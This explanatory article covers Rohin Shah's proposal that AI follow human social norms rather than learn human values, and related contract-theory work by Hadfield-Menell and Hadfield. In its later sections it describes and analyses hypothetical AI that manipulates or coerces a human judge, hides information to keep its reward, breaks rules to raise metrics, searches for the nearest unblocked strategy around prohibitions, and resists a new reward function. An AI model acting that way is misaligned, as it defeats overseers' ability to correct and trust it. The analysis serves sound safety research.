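# Learning human social norms instead of human values as a target for AI alignment

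## What the proposal says

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, and researchers had often assumed that this requires a machine that knows what people value. On 20 January 2019, Rohin Shah suggested a smaller target in *Following human norms*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety. He proposed a machine that infers and follows the norms people already share. In Shah's example, a person who hires a cleaner asks for clean rooms and doesn't mention the vases, but the cleaner still knows not to smash one on purpose. Shah thought that following such norms might be enough to avoid a catastrophe, even while nobody could say what human values are.

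In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Lucas Perry introduced Shah as a fifth-year doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who also compiled a weekly digest of alignment research. The idea that machines should respect norms predates Shah's proposal. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already called it commonplace to say that autonomous agents will have to follow social norms and laws. Shah's digest, the Alignment Newsletter, had listed norm-following systems as one alternative to machines that maximise a function. Shah added a claim about how much norms alone might contribute to safety.

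### Norms and rewards

A norm is a group's shared standard that classes behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and the group upholds it through its reactions. If most people in an office drink coffee in the morning but nobody minds a colleague who drinks tea, drinking coffee is only a habit. Leaving other people's lunches alone is a norm, because people frown at a colleague who eats someone else's, complain, or perhaps stop inviting them along. Any reaction that leaves the person who broke the norm worse off is a sanction, and sanctions range from disapproving looks to prison. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI and is one of the researchers behind *Legible Normativity*, still defends the idea that alignment rests on such standards. In *Alignment is social*, her 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, she argued that human societies align their members by bringing behaviour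 into line with shared classifications of what is acceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

AI researchers often describe what they want from a machine with a reward function, also called a utility function. This function gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every square metre of clean floor. Breaking a vase doesn't change its score, so if the quickest route to the far corner goes through a vase, the robot has no reason to avoid it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but will then have to consider the cat, the neighbour's post and whatever else the robot might encounter.

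Norms differ from reward functions in form as well as in content. A robot that maximises reward looks for the available action whose result scores highest, and usually there is one best answer. A prohibition is a constraint, which means that it rules out some actions and is satisfied equally well by any of the rest. A reader who commented on Shah's essay thought the most important feature of norm following for AI research was that there is no single "norm-optimal" way to behave. Shah agreed, and he counted this among the unsolved problems of his proposal, since most methods for training AI systems optimise something and norm following is not obviously an optimisation problem.

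### Why Shah's series moved away from learning values

The norms essay comes late in *Value Learning*, a series that Shah started on the Alignment Forum in 2018 and finished on 3 February 2019. The series opens with what he called ambitious value learning, which means inferring from human behaviour a utility function good enough that a very capable AI could safely maximise it without supervision. This is appealing because people are bad at writing such a function by hand, and small errors in it can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates when it has enough data.

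In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah considered ambitious value learning with unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including the results of placing a person in any simulated environment with false memories of the life that led there. He asked only whether one could then define the behaviour people would want from the machine, and set aside how to produce it. He told a reader that even with these assumptions the problem was difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

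The main difficulty in learning values from behaviour is that people make mistakes. A common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from what people do, using an assumption about how their behaviour follows from the reward. A machine can match people by copying them, mistakes included, but to do better it has to identify which of their actions were mistakes. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah gave hyperbolic discounting as a standard case, in which people discount the future more steeply than is plausibly rational. Suppose someone divides the value of a sum by one plus the number of days they have to wait for it. They prefer 10 dollars today to 15 tomorrow, because 15 divided by 2 is only 7.50. But they prefer 15 dollars in thirty-one days to 10 in thirty (about 47 cents against 32), and when the thirtieth day arrives they will want to switch to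 the 10. Their choices are consistent both with really caring that much more about today, in which case a helpful machine should get them the 10 dollars, and with having a weakness that the machine should work around.

Shah wrote in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) that learning all of human value requires dividing human behaviour into a part that comes from values and a part that comes from beliefs and planning, and that there is no clear way to do this. One could assume a model of human error and use it to infer the values, but this approach seems quite fragile when the model is wrong, and even an infinite supply of further behaviour does not show which model is right. The series Shah gathered includes a post on this problem titled *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*.

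There may also be no finished set of values for the machine to find, because people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has met before. One reader of the first essay added that different experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so the simulated lives would not add up to one consistent utility function. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has a reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI optimises some expected utility, not only his. The reader then suggested that the machine could first learn only how people want to live while they work out their values, and then learn the values from people living that way. Shah thought this was better than most proposals, but he pointed out that it still contains a model of error, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go, although they may well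 be wrong about that too.

A reader of the 2020 review asked why it would be a catastrophe if a machine took human mistakes for human values, since it would then behave much like a person, mistakes included. Shah largely accepted the point. He replied that inverse reinforcement learning does this by default, and that the writers who call value learning hard are worried about getting beyond human performance, presumably because competition will push developers to build such systems. He added that it was disputed whether a machine that imitates people is safe. The case against ambitious value learning is therefore strongest for a machine that must judge what is good for people better than they do. Shah did not think ambitious value learning was hopeless even then. His review mentions the possibility of a utility function that is merely adequate, and of a machine that stays uncertain about the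 function and keeps revising it as it observes people.

Shah summarized that second possibility the day before he posted the norms essay, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (22 January 2019). A machine that is uncertain about its reward function has less reason to resist correction. If a person reaches for the off switch, that is strong evidence that what the machine was doing was bad and that it should at least stop. The scheme assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates the machine considers, but Shah thought that in practice it probably would not be.

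After the essays on ambitious value learning, the series goes on to "revisit the arguments for utility functions in the first place", as the *Value Learning* introduction puts it. The essays of January 2019 consider less ambitious aims. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) describes trying to produce the behaviour people want within a limited domain or task, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest method is to have a machine imitate people. A machine can also learn from a supervisor's preferences between two pieces of behaviour, and this can take it past human skill, because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves. Narrowness is a matter of degree. A system that works out what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is very broad. If the domain covers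 every possible situation, the problem is again that of ambitious value learning.

### The argument for norms

In his argument for norms, Shah grants that a machine would need to know people's values to do exactly what they want. But he argues that people do not need such a machine right away. As long as the AI systems they build in the meantime never fail badly enough to stop them from learning and building better ones, steady progress will eventually lead to systems that do what they want.

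Under this standard, a robot may break a vase or even ruin a company, since people can learn from the damage and build the next robot differently. But it must not make even one error that takes away their power to build the next one. The standard also assumes that people who keep the chance to improve their machines will use it well, and the argument gives no support for that assumption.

Shah next separates learning what to do from learning what not to do. He says ordinary AI research will keep making progress on the first, but safety research has to make progress on the second, because catastrophe happens when a system does not know what not to do. He mostly asserts this rather than defending it, but commercial incentives make it plausible. A cleaning robot that doesn't clean won't sell, while one that cleans well but does something terrible once in ten thousand hours may sell for quite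 a while.

The division is less clear than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that a robot can trap people in a room just by standing still in the doorway. Some norms also require action, such as helping an injured person in the street. And a system may know what people forbid but still look for a way around it. Shah's readers raised this problem, which depends on what else drives the system.

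People also have to work out what not to do, and they manage it fairly well. Children learn norms against littering, taking other people's things, and saying certain things in public, without first being taught a theory of human value. Shah drew here on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that even a written contract depends on unwritten norms for its meaning. If an AI system could infer and follow human norms, it might avoid catastrophe for much the same reason that most people do.

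Shah thought the new part of the proposal was having the AI system learn norms. Researchers had already worked on limiting what an AI system may do, for instance with impact measures, which penalise a system for the side effects of its actions. Shah said that this work tries to define what not to do. One reader objected to the word "define" because some recent impact measures set a general penalty, whose consequences depend on the system's surroundings, rather than listing things to leave alone. Shah replied that he mostly meant that the content is not learned. In the office kitchen, a penalty for side effects might well discourage a robot from emptying the fridge, but the robot would have to learn from the people who work there that the yoghurt on the second shelf belongs to someone.

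The reader who noted the lack of a "norm-optimal" policy also observed that the proposal combines several ideas: norms are prohibitions, they leave much of behaviour open, and they belong to groups. Researchers could study any one of these alone, for example by learning constraints for a single agent. Shah agreed, but he was "a lot more optimistic" about research that addressed all of them together, because he thought they interact.

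In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah said that norm inference, which means working out a group's norms from its behaviour, speech, sanctions or surroundings, is probably not a kind of narrow value learning. He gave two differences. Narrow value learning learns what to do as well as what not to do. It can also work with one person on their own, while norm inference seems likely to give good results only where there are several agents. For example, most drivers do not care which side of the road everyone keeps to, so long as everyone keeps to the same side. A machine that studied one driver's wishes, with no other cars about, would learn that the driver wants to arrive safely, but not which side to drive on. To learn that rule, it would have to study drivers together. Shah still included the essay in the series because he expected that techniques for learning values might be useful for inferring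 norms.

### What success would look like

If the approach worked, people would remain in charge of where the world is going. They would use AI systems as tools to make better decisions and invent better technology, and the results might look to us now like the work of a superhuman intelligence. Shah did not rule out that people might later want a machine that settles space and arranges it according to human values without supervision. They could take their time to reflect on what those values are and solve the alignment problem for machines that pursue goals of their own before building it. The hard philosophical questions would remain, but they would no longer be urgent.

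Shah noted that this closely resembles Comprehensive AI Services, a model Eric Drexler set out in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Drexler described a large collection of specialised services that together can do any task, including developing new services. He doubted that advanced AI must be one very capable agent with a goal. In his model, agents are one kind of product among others, and progress does not depend on them. Both proposals leave the decisions to people and have machines do particular jobs.

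Drexler's model is largely a forecast, and its critics say that integrated, agent-like systems will eventually outperform collections of services. Shah partly agreed. In the newsletter issue that summarises the norms essay, he wrote that he expected the first powerful AI systems to be modular and more integrated ones to replace them eventually. His proposal doesn't require modular systems, since an integrated agent could follow norms too. But people find it easier to stay in charge of tools than of a general agent, so the success story may describe a temporary period better than a permanent state. Shah also writes in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that a world of AI services need not be safe. The traditional risks may be less likely, but risks that emerge from the interaction of many services may be greater.

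### The limits Shah set

Shah claimed that following norms is *plausibly* sufficient to avoid catastrophe. It would not by itself give an AI system human values, and he called it a weaker standard than ambitious value learning. A norm-following system might do nothing outrageous and still do little good. He also accepted that norm following has its own problems, mainly that powerful AI will change the world quickly and may make existing norms outdated. To refute his claim, a critic would have to show that a system could cause an irreversible disaster while keeping every norm, not just that it would fail to make the world as good as it could be.

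Shah argued that norms may be significantly easier to learn than values, chiefly because people manage to learn them. He added that he was not comparing norm following with other approaches such as corrigibility. A corrigible system tries to keep people in control, for instance by letting them correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility may even have an advantage. In his review, Shah called it particularly easy to verify because it seems not to depend on the domain in which the system works. Norms do depend on the domain, and those of a hospital ward differ from those of a football ground. The essay therefore gives a reason to prefer learning norms to learning all of human value, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer learning norms to building a corrigible system.

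Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had argued in their paper on contracts that AI systems will need to read human norms if they are ever to be aligned with human values. This differs from Shah's claim that norms might be enough to prevent the worst, and either claim could be true without the other. For example, a machine might need norms to make sense of any instruction and still be dangerous once it had them. Work on norms would then still be worth doing, but it would not achieve what Shah hoped.

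## Why every instruction depends on unwritten norms

Economists who study delegation call the person who wants a job done the principal and the person who does it the agent. In theory, the principal could write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, so that the agent has no reason to do anything the principal doesn't want. In practice nobody can write one, so people rely on incomplete contracts, which leave out much of what may happen. Most of these work anyway. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield asked what makes them work and whether the same things could help align AI systems.

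### Missing terms

Economists have studied several reasons why contracts leave things out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of them. Suppose a family hires a builder to put in a kitchen. They will not think of everything that could go wrong, and drafting a clause for every possible fault in the walls would cost more than repairing the faults. They want careful work, but a court could not check for it at a reasonable cost. They may leave some questions open on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once the old cupboards are off the wall, or because a judge could decide later with better information. If the builder knows that his tile supplier often delivers late, he may avoid proposing a clause about delays, because it would reveal the problem and weaken his bargaining position.

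In their comparison, the designer is the principal, the AI system is the agent and the reward function is the contract. When the reward function fails to reflect something people care about, the contract has a missing term. Designers overlook circumstances, as the family does, and they run short of time and money. They also want some things that no known training method can produce, much as the court can't enforce carefulness. They may plan to revise the reward later. A robot that predicts this revision may withhold information to keep its current reward, just as the builder stays silent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect missing terms even when they have done their work well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper from 2020, makes the same comparison.

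A missing term can do more damage when the contract pays well for something else. Suppose a carpenter works ten hours a day, and the day's value to the workshop's owner is the hours spent making chairs multiplied by the hours spent maintaining the tools. On a flat wage, the carpenter divides the day evenly, as the owner asked, and the day is worth 25. If the owner then pays a bonus for every chair, the carpenter may spend nine hours on chairs and one on the tools, which produces more chairs but lowers the day's value to 9. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for a task that is easy to measure, so that it draws less effort away from a task that is hard to measure.

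Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on this result to warn that a designer who concentrates on what can be measured may make the system worse at everything else. But the economists' remedy is harder to apply to robots. A smaller bonus helps with a carpenter who also takes some pride in the tools. If a robot's only reward is one point per chair, cutting it to half a point changes nothing, because the plan with the most chairs still scores highest. The designer has to give the robot some other reason to look after the tools.

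### The worker and the vase

The paper's main example comes from earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues on accidents in AI. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room with no obstacles. When people put the robot to use, a vase stands in its path. Suppose the robot earns one point per box and can move 60 boxes an hour by going through the vase, or 55 by going around it. Like the cleaning robot that scored points only for clean floor, it loses no points for damage, so it goes through the vase.

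If the owner instead hires a woman on the same terms, with a fixed payment per box and no mention of vases, she walks round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to an implied term in her contract, beyond the written agreement, that penalizes breaking the vase. If she broke it, the owner might charge her for it or dismiss her, other employers might hear about it, and she might feel guilty or incompetent.

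Courts supply some implied terms when they fill gaps in a disputed contract. Others come from custom and reputation. Businesses often rely on what economists call relational contracts, which the parties enforce themselves by criticising or dropping a partner who behaves badly. Legal scholars stressed this outside support for decades before economists took much notice of it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI researchers to recognise its importance too.

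The implied term is more complicated than a rule against breaking vases. In one version of the paper's story, the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, so nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. In each case the worker has to judge what the people around her would condemn, which the paper describes as common sense about "what actions society will sanction".

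### What a robot would need

In the paper's section on contract law (Section 5 of the long version), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that to do the same, a robot would first need the human ability to read and predict how a community's normative structure will respond to an action. By normative structure they mean the rules, customs and institutions through which people decide what was wrong. Their slides for a May 2018 talk, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, define normativity as "systems for classifying behavior as sanctionable or not". Second, the robot would need to give negative weight to actions it expects the community to classify as sanctionable.

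The paper gives no formula, but a simple version might look like this:

score = boxes moved − (weight × probability that people would condemn the action)

Suppose the weight is 50 and, in an ordinary house, the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that people would condemn it for breaking the vase. Going straight then scores 60 − 45 = 15 and going round scores 55, so the robot goes round. When the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, the probability might fall to 0.02. Going straight now scores 59, so the robot goes straight. If the vase is sacred to the patients, the probability rises again, which strengthens the robot's reason to take the detour. The designer has not written a rule for any of these cases.

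People keep to implied terms partly because others can punish violations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that these penalties seem difficult to apply to AI, since a robot has no wages to lose. But people also internalise penalties, and feel shame at judgments they only imagine. Adam Smith wrote in 1759 of viewing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers could build something similar by making the robot incur a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful. The probability in the formula above must therefore be the chance that people would condemn the action if they knew about it. If it were the chance that they find out, the robot would go round the vase only when somebody was in the house.

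*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) challenges the second ability. It argues that a reward can instil a norm only as a penalty for breaking it, and can't remove an action from the options a system weighs. In the ordinary house, the penalty for breaking the vase is 45 boxes, so a robot that could gain 46 by breaking it would do so. This is a problem for anyone who thinks of norms as constraints, since a constraint should hold however many boxes are at stake. A designer could have the robot discard every action that people would probably condemn and then choose the best of the rest. This would give the right answer for all of the vases above, regardless of the number of boxes, but the robot would still gain from underestimating the probability of condemnation. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* therefore looks for a solution in norms that are enforced by something other than the training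 reward, where nothing the system writes can affect the enforcement. It adds that current alignment training has no place for such norms.

### The warning against embedding norms

A warning in the paper seems to count against Shah's proposal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say they are not suggesting that designers embed a community's particular norms and values in an AI system. They think this is "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract" because norms vary so much between groups and depend so heavily on context.

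Shah took this to mean that designers should not define the norms themselves, but he saw no objection to having a machine learn them. He pointed out that the paper also asks for tools that would let a robot read and predict the responses of human normative structure "whatever its content". Later work supports his reading. In *Legible Normativity*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that designers often cannot give an AI agent a complete list of rules, so it has to learn what a group's rules are and how people apply them. Hadfield gave a further reason in a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* The highway code requires drivers to stop at a red light, but someone who watches many cars drive through one on an empty road at night may conclude that people there accept this, which a designer who had only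 copied the written rule would miss.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can work out how a group's system of norms operates, and can do so again when the group is different. This takes more than learning one community's norms. A machine that learned one town's norms from a million examples and then applied them unchanged for years would have learned norms, as Shah wanted. But it would misjudge what people expected in the next town, and eventually in the first town too, as its norms changed. The broader ability is harder to build, but it is also more useful to Shah, who worried that powerful AI would make existing norms outdated.

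### Necessary or sufficient

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary in how confidently they claim that alignment requires norms. In one place they "conjecture" that any robust solution will need normative resources from outside the reward function, but in their conclusion they say that alignment will "inevitably" require tools for using them. They argue that reward functions will always have gaps, and that outside norms fill the gaps in human contracts. The first step is well supported, but the second is an analogy. A critic might reply that a robot could instead fill the gaps by learning its owner's preferences so thoroughly that it avoids breaking a vase because she likes it.

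That reply leads back to ambitious value learning and its difficulties. It also works best when only one person matters. The paper cites Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the point that nobody can build a coherent measure of social welfare purely from individuals' assessments of their own good. Somebody has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and some people's values will lose out. Communities make many of these judgments through their norms and laws. A robot that affects a whole street therefore seems to need norms even if it knows exactly what each resident wants. This is probably a better argument that norms are necessary than the vase example.

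Shah's claim that norms are plausibly sufficient to avoid catastrophe concerns a more modest outcome, but it requires a machine to follow norms reliably, even when it would gain by breaking them. Understanding norms does not ensure this, since a good con artist understands them very well and still breaks them for gain. The claim that norms are necessary requires only that a machine without access to them would misread its instructions.

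### How far an AI resembles a human worker

Shah partly supported his claim with the same analogy. He described shared norms, with law and punishment interpreted according to them, as the tried and tested way to deal with human agents. Any weakness in the analogy therefore weakens his claim more than the paper's. The woman carrying the boxes grew up among people who own vases, has reason to fear dismissal, and could not take over the house even if she wanted to. An AI system may differ from her in all three respects.

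The difference in background has narrowed since 2018. The paper's robot knew only boxes, while today's AI agents run on language models that have learned from an enormous amount of writing about ordinary life, though they still have to recognise which part of it applies. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks what implicit limits the agent should observe. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the request looked simple but a good response depended on unstated matters, such as privacy or a risk of serious damage, that the agent could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Models newer than the February 2026 test may well do better, but the result suggests that knowing about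 the world does not guarantee that an agent will notice what an instruction leaves unstated.

An agent may also notice the term and break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate incomplete contracts and carry them out. The agents broke the contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) sets out to measure a similar failure, in which agents understand a rule but break it to improve a performance figure, without being told to. These are failures of the second ability in the paper, and better prediction of norms would not fix them.

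With human agents, the usual remedy is enforcement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that the law handles vague instructions through rules about what authority they reasonably imply, backed by penalties for misbehaviour. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking an organisation's standards. The contracting study concludes that AI agents will need real institutional incentives, while Kolt doubts whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Penalties on the companies that build or use the agents could help, though they would influence the agents only indirectly, by giving the companies a reason to behave well.

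The remaining difference is power. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that fears of AI agents taking control do not fit the large literature on how delegation fails. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off with more capable advisers. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, replied with cases such as that of Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. He argued that economists mostly study delegation where strong institutions punish the worst abuses. A commenter objected that such a list proves little unless child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones. The objection is fair, but the cases do show that an agent can take everything from a principal when nobody can stop it.

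The economic literature hardly covers this case, so it can't settle the matter. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two papers. They also found that most models assume a court will enforce the contract. One reader replied that for AI the "contract" is a metaphor for the motivation people give the system, which the system would have reason to preserve. If so, missing terms become more dangerous, because the system would also preserve the gaps in its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had raised a related problem. A principal who discovers a mistake in a contract may have to pay the agent to accept new terms, and people might likewise have to offer a powerful AI something in return for accepting a new reward function.

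Carlier and Davidson thought that people would soon realise if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using the systems. This would be true of a system that breaks its contracts early and often, but people would get no such warning from one that kept its contracts until it was too powerful to switch off.

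## How following norms could limit catastrophic error

Ambitious value learning and norm following both aim to avoid catastrophe. According to the introduction to *Value Learning*, ambitious value learning tries to do this by giving the AI the correct utility function. The AI would have to learn that function from limited evidence and then maximise it, and maximising a nearly correct estimate can produce very bad results. Norms help only if an AI that has learned them slightly wrong does less damage than one that has learned values slightly wrong.

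### Why maximising a good estimate can go wrong

A machine can learn a reward function only from situations that people have shown or described to it. Its estimates may be excellent for plans that resemble those situations, but for other plans they are partly guesswork, and some will be too high and others too low. The overestimates are dangerous because a machine that looks for the highest score will tend to find them. It passes over the plans it underestimates, so those errors do little harm.

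Suppose the best familiar plan for running a household is worth 100 points, and a robot estimates this correctly. The robot can also think of unfamiliar plans, which are all worth 0, but its estimates of them vary randomly around 0 on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. If the robot considers ten such plans, the highest estimate will typically be about 62, so it will nearly always stay with the familiar plan. If it considers 10,000, the highest estimate will be about 154, and it will choose a worthless plan, even though it knows as much as before and has only considered more options. If a few of the unfamiliar plans are disastrous rather than worthless, it may well choose one of those.

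Having a human judge the output doesn't remove the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* considers a system that writes stories for a person to score. A system much smarter than the judge might manipulate or coerce the judge into giving a bad story a high score. A less capable system might plagiarise, which can be easier than detecting plagiarism because the judge would have to search a much larger pool of texts.

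Catastrophic errors can arise partly from how a machine interprets its reward. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, wrote that researchers implicitly treat a reward function as a description of the best behaviour in every possible situation. He thought a method called inverse reward design made a more realistic assumption, that the reward function is evidence about what works well in the setting where the designer trained the machine and supports weaker conclusions about other settings. A robot trained in an empty room would then treat its reward as weak evidence about how to act around vases, and it could slow down or ask. But it would still need a norm to tell it whether people mind if it breaks one.

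People also disagree most about outcomes furthest from ordinary life. The Alignment Newsletter pointed out that people are good at inferring one another's goals yet have very different ideas of how the future should go. Two neighbours may agree about noise, parking and bins, but want completely different things for the year 3000. A utility function that fits what both of them do this week may therefore be unsuitable for a machine to optimise over the long term.

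### Putting the norm in a separate condition

A machine that maximises a learned reward solves this problem:

choose the plan p with the highest E[R(p)]

R is its estimate of everything people care about, and E stands for the average over what might happen. A norm-following machine solves a different problem:

choose the plan p with the highest E[T(p)], among plans for which N(p) = permitted

T measures only how well the task is done, for instance by counting clean rooms. N is the learned norm, which sorts plans into permitted and forbidden. A machine might infer N from people's behaviour and other evidence.

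In the first problem, R must correctly weigh clean floors against vases, cats and privacy for every plan the machine could consider. In the second, T can be crude because the designer doesn't rely on it to protect the cat. N only has to classify each plan as permitted or forbidden, and no number of clean rooms can make a forbidden plan acceptable. But N must be correct for every plan that T ranks highly, so the designer has replaced one hard estimate with another that may be easier.

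Shah pointed to one training method that already handled constraints, Constrained Policy Optimization from 2017. It raises a system's reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit set by the designer, and it is designed to stay within that limit throughout training. Later methods trained language models under the same kind of limit. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023, trains one model to predict how helpful people will find an answer and another to predict how harmful they will find it. It then trains the language model to raise the first score while keeping the average of the second below a limit.

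A limit on an average is weaker than a prohibition. Suppose we score a catastrophe as 1 and everything else as 0. A system that causes a catastrophe once in every thousand runs meets an average limit of 0.001. That rate may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for errors that take away people's power to build a better system. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* has the stricter aim of training a system that never behaves catastrophically in use. It measures the system's performance and its probability of catastrophe separately.

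### Which feature of norms makes a machine safer

Norms mostly prohibit actions, leave much of behaviour open, and belong to groups. The reader who distinguished these features thought that the prohibitions probably matter most for preventing catastrophe, although most learning techniques could also be used to learn duties to act.

Norms seem to limit catastrophic error more through the freedom they leave than through their prohibitions, which a reward function can also include as large penalties. For example, a dishwashing robot that must use as little water as possible always has a reason to look for further savings, and it may end up leaving the plates dirty or wiping them with something unpleasant. A robot that must not use more than 100 litres a day can use 90 and stop looking for savings. If its designers got the limit slightly wrong, the household wastes a few litres.

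A duty to act can leave the same freedom as a prohibition. For example, there are many acceptable ways to help an injured person, and nobody has to find the best one. Shah, however, thought this freedom was very tightly linked to norms being prohibitions.

A machine that learns a group's norms starts from judgments many people have already had to reconcile, which is why one of Shah's readers liked the proposal. Groups also deal with harm that arises when agents compete. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that post misleading content to compete for engagement. An honest agent would lose attention to the others, so it helps if a norm against misleading content binds all of them and somebody enforces it. But enforcement usually comes after the act, which is too late if the act has removed everyone who could enforce the norm.

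For the catastrophes that concerned Shah, most of the protection comes from the machine's freedom to choose any acceptable plan, while the prohibitions determine which plans are acceptable. That protection is strong only if the machine doesn't use its freedom to search for an extreme plan. In the second formula, the machine does search for one, because it picks the permitted plan with the highest task reward.

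### Ten thousand plans

Suppose, for example, that a robot has 10,000 possible plans, 10 of which are catastrophic. It has learned a norm that permits every harmless plan and has a 1% chance of wrongly permitting each catastrophic one. The errors are independent, so wrongly permitting one catastrophic plan doesn't change the chance that the norm permits another.

If the robot draws a plan at random from those the norm permits, the plan will be catastrophic about once in 100,000 times, compared with once in 1,000 without the norm. This is because the norm permits, on average, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 catastrophic plans and 9,990 harmless ones.

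Now suppose the catastrophic plans score highest on the task. This could happen even if the robot isn't aiming for a catastrophe. For example, it may have found that taking over the town's water supply gets the floors cleanest. The robot will then choose a catastrophic plan if the norm has missed at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. The norm is as accurate as before, but the risk is almost ten thousand times higher.

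| Catastrophic plans among 10,000 | Random choice among permitted plans | Search that prefers catastrophic plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 100,000 | 9.6% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 900 | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 catastrophic plans, the search is almost certain to find one that the norm misses. To bring the risk back below 10%, the norm could miss only about one catastrophic plan in 10,000, a hundredth of the original norm's miss rate.

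The results for the search depend heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. Suppose the robot has instead learned one broad norm against taking control of things that other people depend on, and this norm rules out either all the catastrophic plans or none of them, with the chance of ruling out none still at 1%. The search then fails 1% of the time, whether there are ten catastrophic plans or a thousand. This is a good reason to prefer broad norms to long lists of separate prohibitions. But the error rate may be higher for strange plans, since the robot has seen fewer examples of them. It could be 1% for the catastrophes people have imagined and 50% for the rest.

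Christiano makes a related distinction between benign and malign failures. As Shah summarises it, a system fails benignly when it behaves oddly in a new situation without systematically working against people, and malignly when it applies its intelligence in pursuit of the wrong goal. The random choice resembles a benign failure, and the search resembles a malign one. Shah thought that people could not eliminate all benign failures but that this was probably fine. For a norm-following system, it would be fine only if such failures were rare and people could recover from them. At the first figure in the table, a fleet of robots making 100,000 random choices a day would cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

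### The nearest unblocked strategy

When people forbid a plan that a system prefers, its next choice is often the most similar plan they haven't forbidden, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Suppose designers tell a machine to make people happy, and it starts giving them heroin, so the designers forbid heroin. If the machine obeys but still has the same goal, the next most effective plan may be a different opiate, and when they forbid all opiates, it may be an electrode in the brain, which people don't want either.

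The calculation shows why such repairs can go on for a long time. With 1,000 catastrophic plans, the norm misses ten on average. If the designers discover one and forbid it, the search moves to one of the other nine. They would have to find all ten, and the first one they discover may kill them. *1hr talk intro to AGI safety* compares the problem to cybersecurity. If a very capable system's goals differ at all from people's, it will search for holes in whatever they build to constrain it.

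Shah listed this problem himself, writing that learning what not to do limits a system's behaviour, and that a goal-directed system with enough intelligence will probably find a nearest unblocked strategy. When a reader asked how pessimistic this made him, he said it was too early to tell. He thought such strategies were very likely if the norms were hardcoded and never updated. If the norms evolved, it "might be fine", but they would have to evolve as fast as the world changes.

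This answer works for harm that people can see and survive. After the first opiate, a community could forbid the rest before many people had taken them. It works less well for a plan that does irreversible damage the first time, or for a machine that can go through thousands of plans while people are still discussing one. Updating the norms also does not change the machine's motive. If the machine weights its task reward heavily, each new prohibition becomes another obstacle to get around.

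Another reader described how an AI could cause harm even if it had learned a norm perfectly. Suppose people have a strong norm that anyone may say what they like, and they encourage each other to say interesting things. This does little harm among humans, since even the best talkers can only be so interesting. An AI with far greater skill might produce a sequence of words that takes over the listener's brain and pushes their interest to its maximum. The norm is safe only because of a limit on human ability that nobody thought to write into it. Shah agreed that this was a potential problem and grouped it with cases in which powerful AI requires norms to change quickly.

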